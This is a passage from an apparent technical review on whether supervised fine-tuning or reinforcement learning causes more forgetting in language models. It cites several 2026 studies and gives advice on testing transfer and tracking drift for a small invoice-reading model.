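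Other researchers had less success. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth for SFT on the model's own answers, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same trade-off and proposes lowering the rate only on batches with high loss. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, because smaller batches give the model more updates per pass, which helps when each update is small. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five SFT learning rates and four batch sizes, but their lowest rate was 1e-5, so lower rates might have narrowed their gap too.

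Training on data closer to the model's current outputs also reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training, and it still forgot a lot. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. The model changes after one pass, so its old answers are no longer typical of it. The choice of teacher matters for the same reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model.

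Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that most comparisons give SFT too little data. GRPO learns from eight rollouts per problem, while SFT usually gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, where GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem did worse than GRPO. SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as GRPO had generated, matched GRPO, and SFT on a mixture of solutions from two models beat it. Most of the solutions in the best mixture came from the model that GRPO had already trained, so this approach still required reinforcement learning.

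Some of this transfer may also come from learning the answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, GRPO 45.7%, and one of the SFT models 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so that SFT model probably gave answers the test program couldn't read. MMLU-Pro and one other test, BBH, account for more than half of GRPO's 10-point gain.

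### Evidence from about a thousand examples

Most of this evidence comes from datasets much larger than a small project would have. Training on fewer examples could cause less forgetting because it takes fewer steps, or more forgetting because the model sees each example more often.

The training set in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) is close to the size considered here. Shen fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision model on 1,083 correct solutions that a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote for 807 geometry problems. The transfer test was MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics questions on which the original model scored 68.6%. The score was 70.7% after 100 steps of SFT and 59.1% after 200. With a different prompt, 100 steps gave 65.4%, and further training with GRPO raised that model's score to about 68%. MathVista has 1,000 questions,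 so the 2-point gain could be chance, but the 9.5-point loss is too large to be. Shen ran each setup once and didn't train the original model with GRPO alone, so the study shows how to avoid forgetting with SFT but not which method forgets less.

In the earlier experiments on object detection and fault reports, SFT on small datasets also improved results on new categories and new wordings. These results don't support the idea that SFT on a small dataset only memorizes, but neither experiment changed the rules as drastically as the card game did.

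### Testing an invoice reader

The easiest way to test transfer is to keep all the invoices from a few suppliers out of training, which needs no extra labels. A second test can use different instructions, such as asking for the date in another format or for the tax instead of the total. Researchers should also run both tests on the untrained model, because a low score on a harder test doesn't mean that training made the model worse.

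Public benchmarks for measuring forgetting already have labels, and it makes sense to add some real requests from the model's users. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories, including code, general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and found that a small subset was enough for choosing settings. One of their selection rules sets a limit on the drop in performance and chooses the version with the highest gain on the training task within that limit. The limit has to be large enough to measure. If training turns 5% of 500 answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the measured drop is 1 point with a standard error of 1.3, so a limit of 1 point would select mostly on noise.

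A model can seem to have forgotten a skill when only the format of its answers has changed, which is easy to spot by reading the failed outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for deeper changes by comparing models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain what their SFT models lost.

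Tracking drift during training takes little compute and no labels. The untrained model writes one answer to each of 200 prompts, and both it and the model being trained calculate the log probability of each answer. The average difference between their log probabilities estimates the drift. If drift keeps rising while validation accuracy stays level, further training is probably doing more harm than good.

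Forgetting matters less when the model is used for only one task. With LoRA, switching off the added weights also restores the original model for other requests. That doesn't help when a single request needs both old and new abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), where SFT cut general scores by 33.2 points on average, gives the example of a mathematics problem to be answered in lowercase letters. A similar test for a model trained to read invoices is to ask for the total and a one-sentence explanation in the customer's language.
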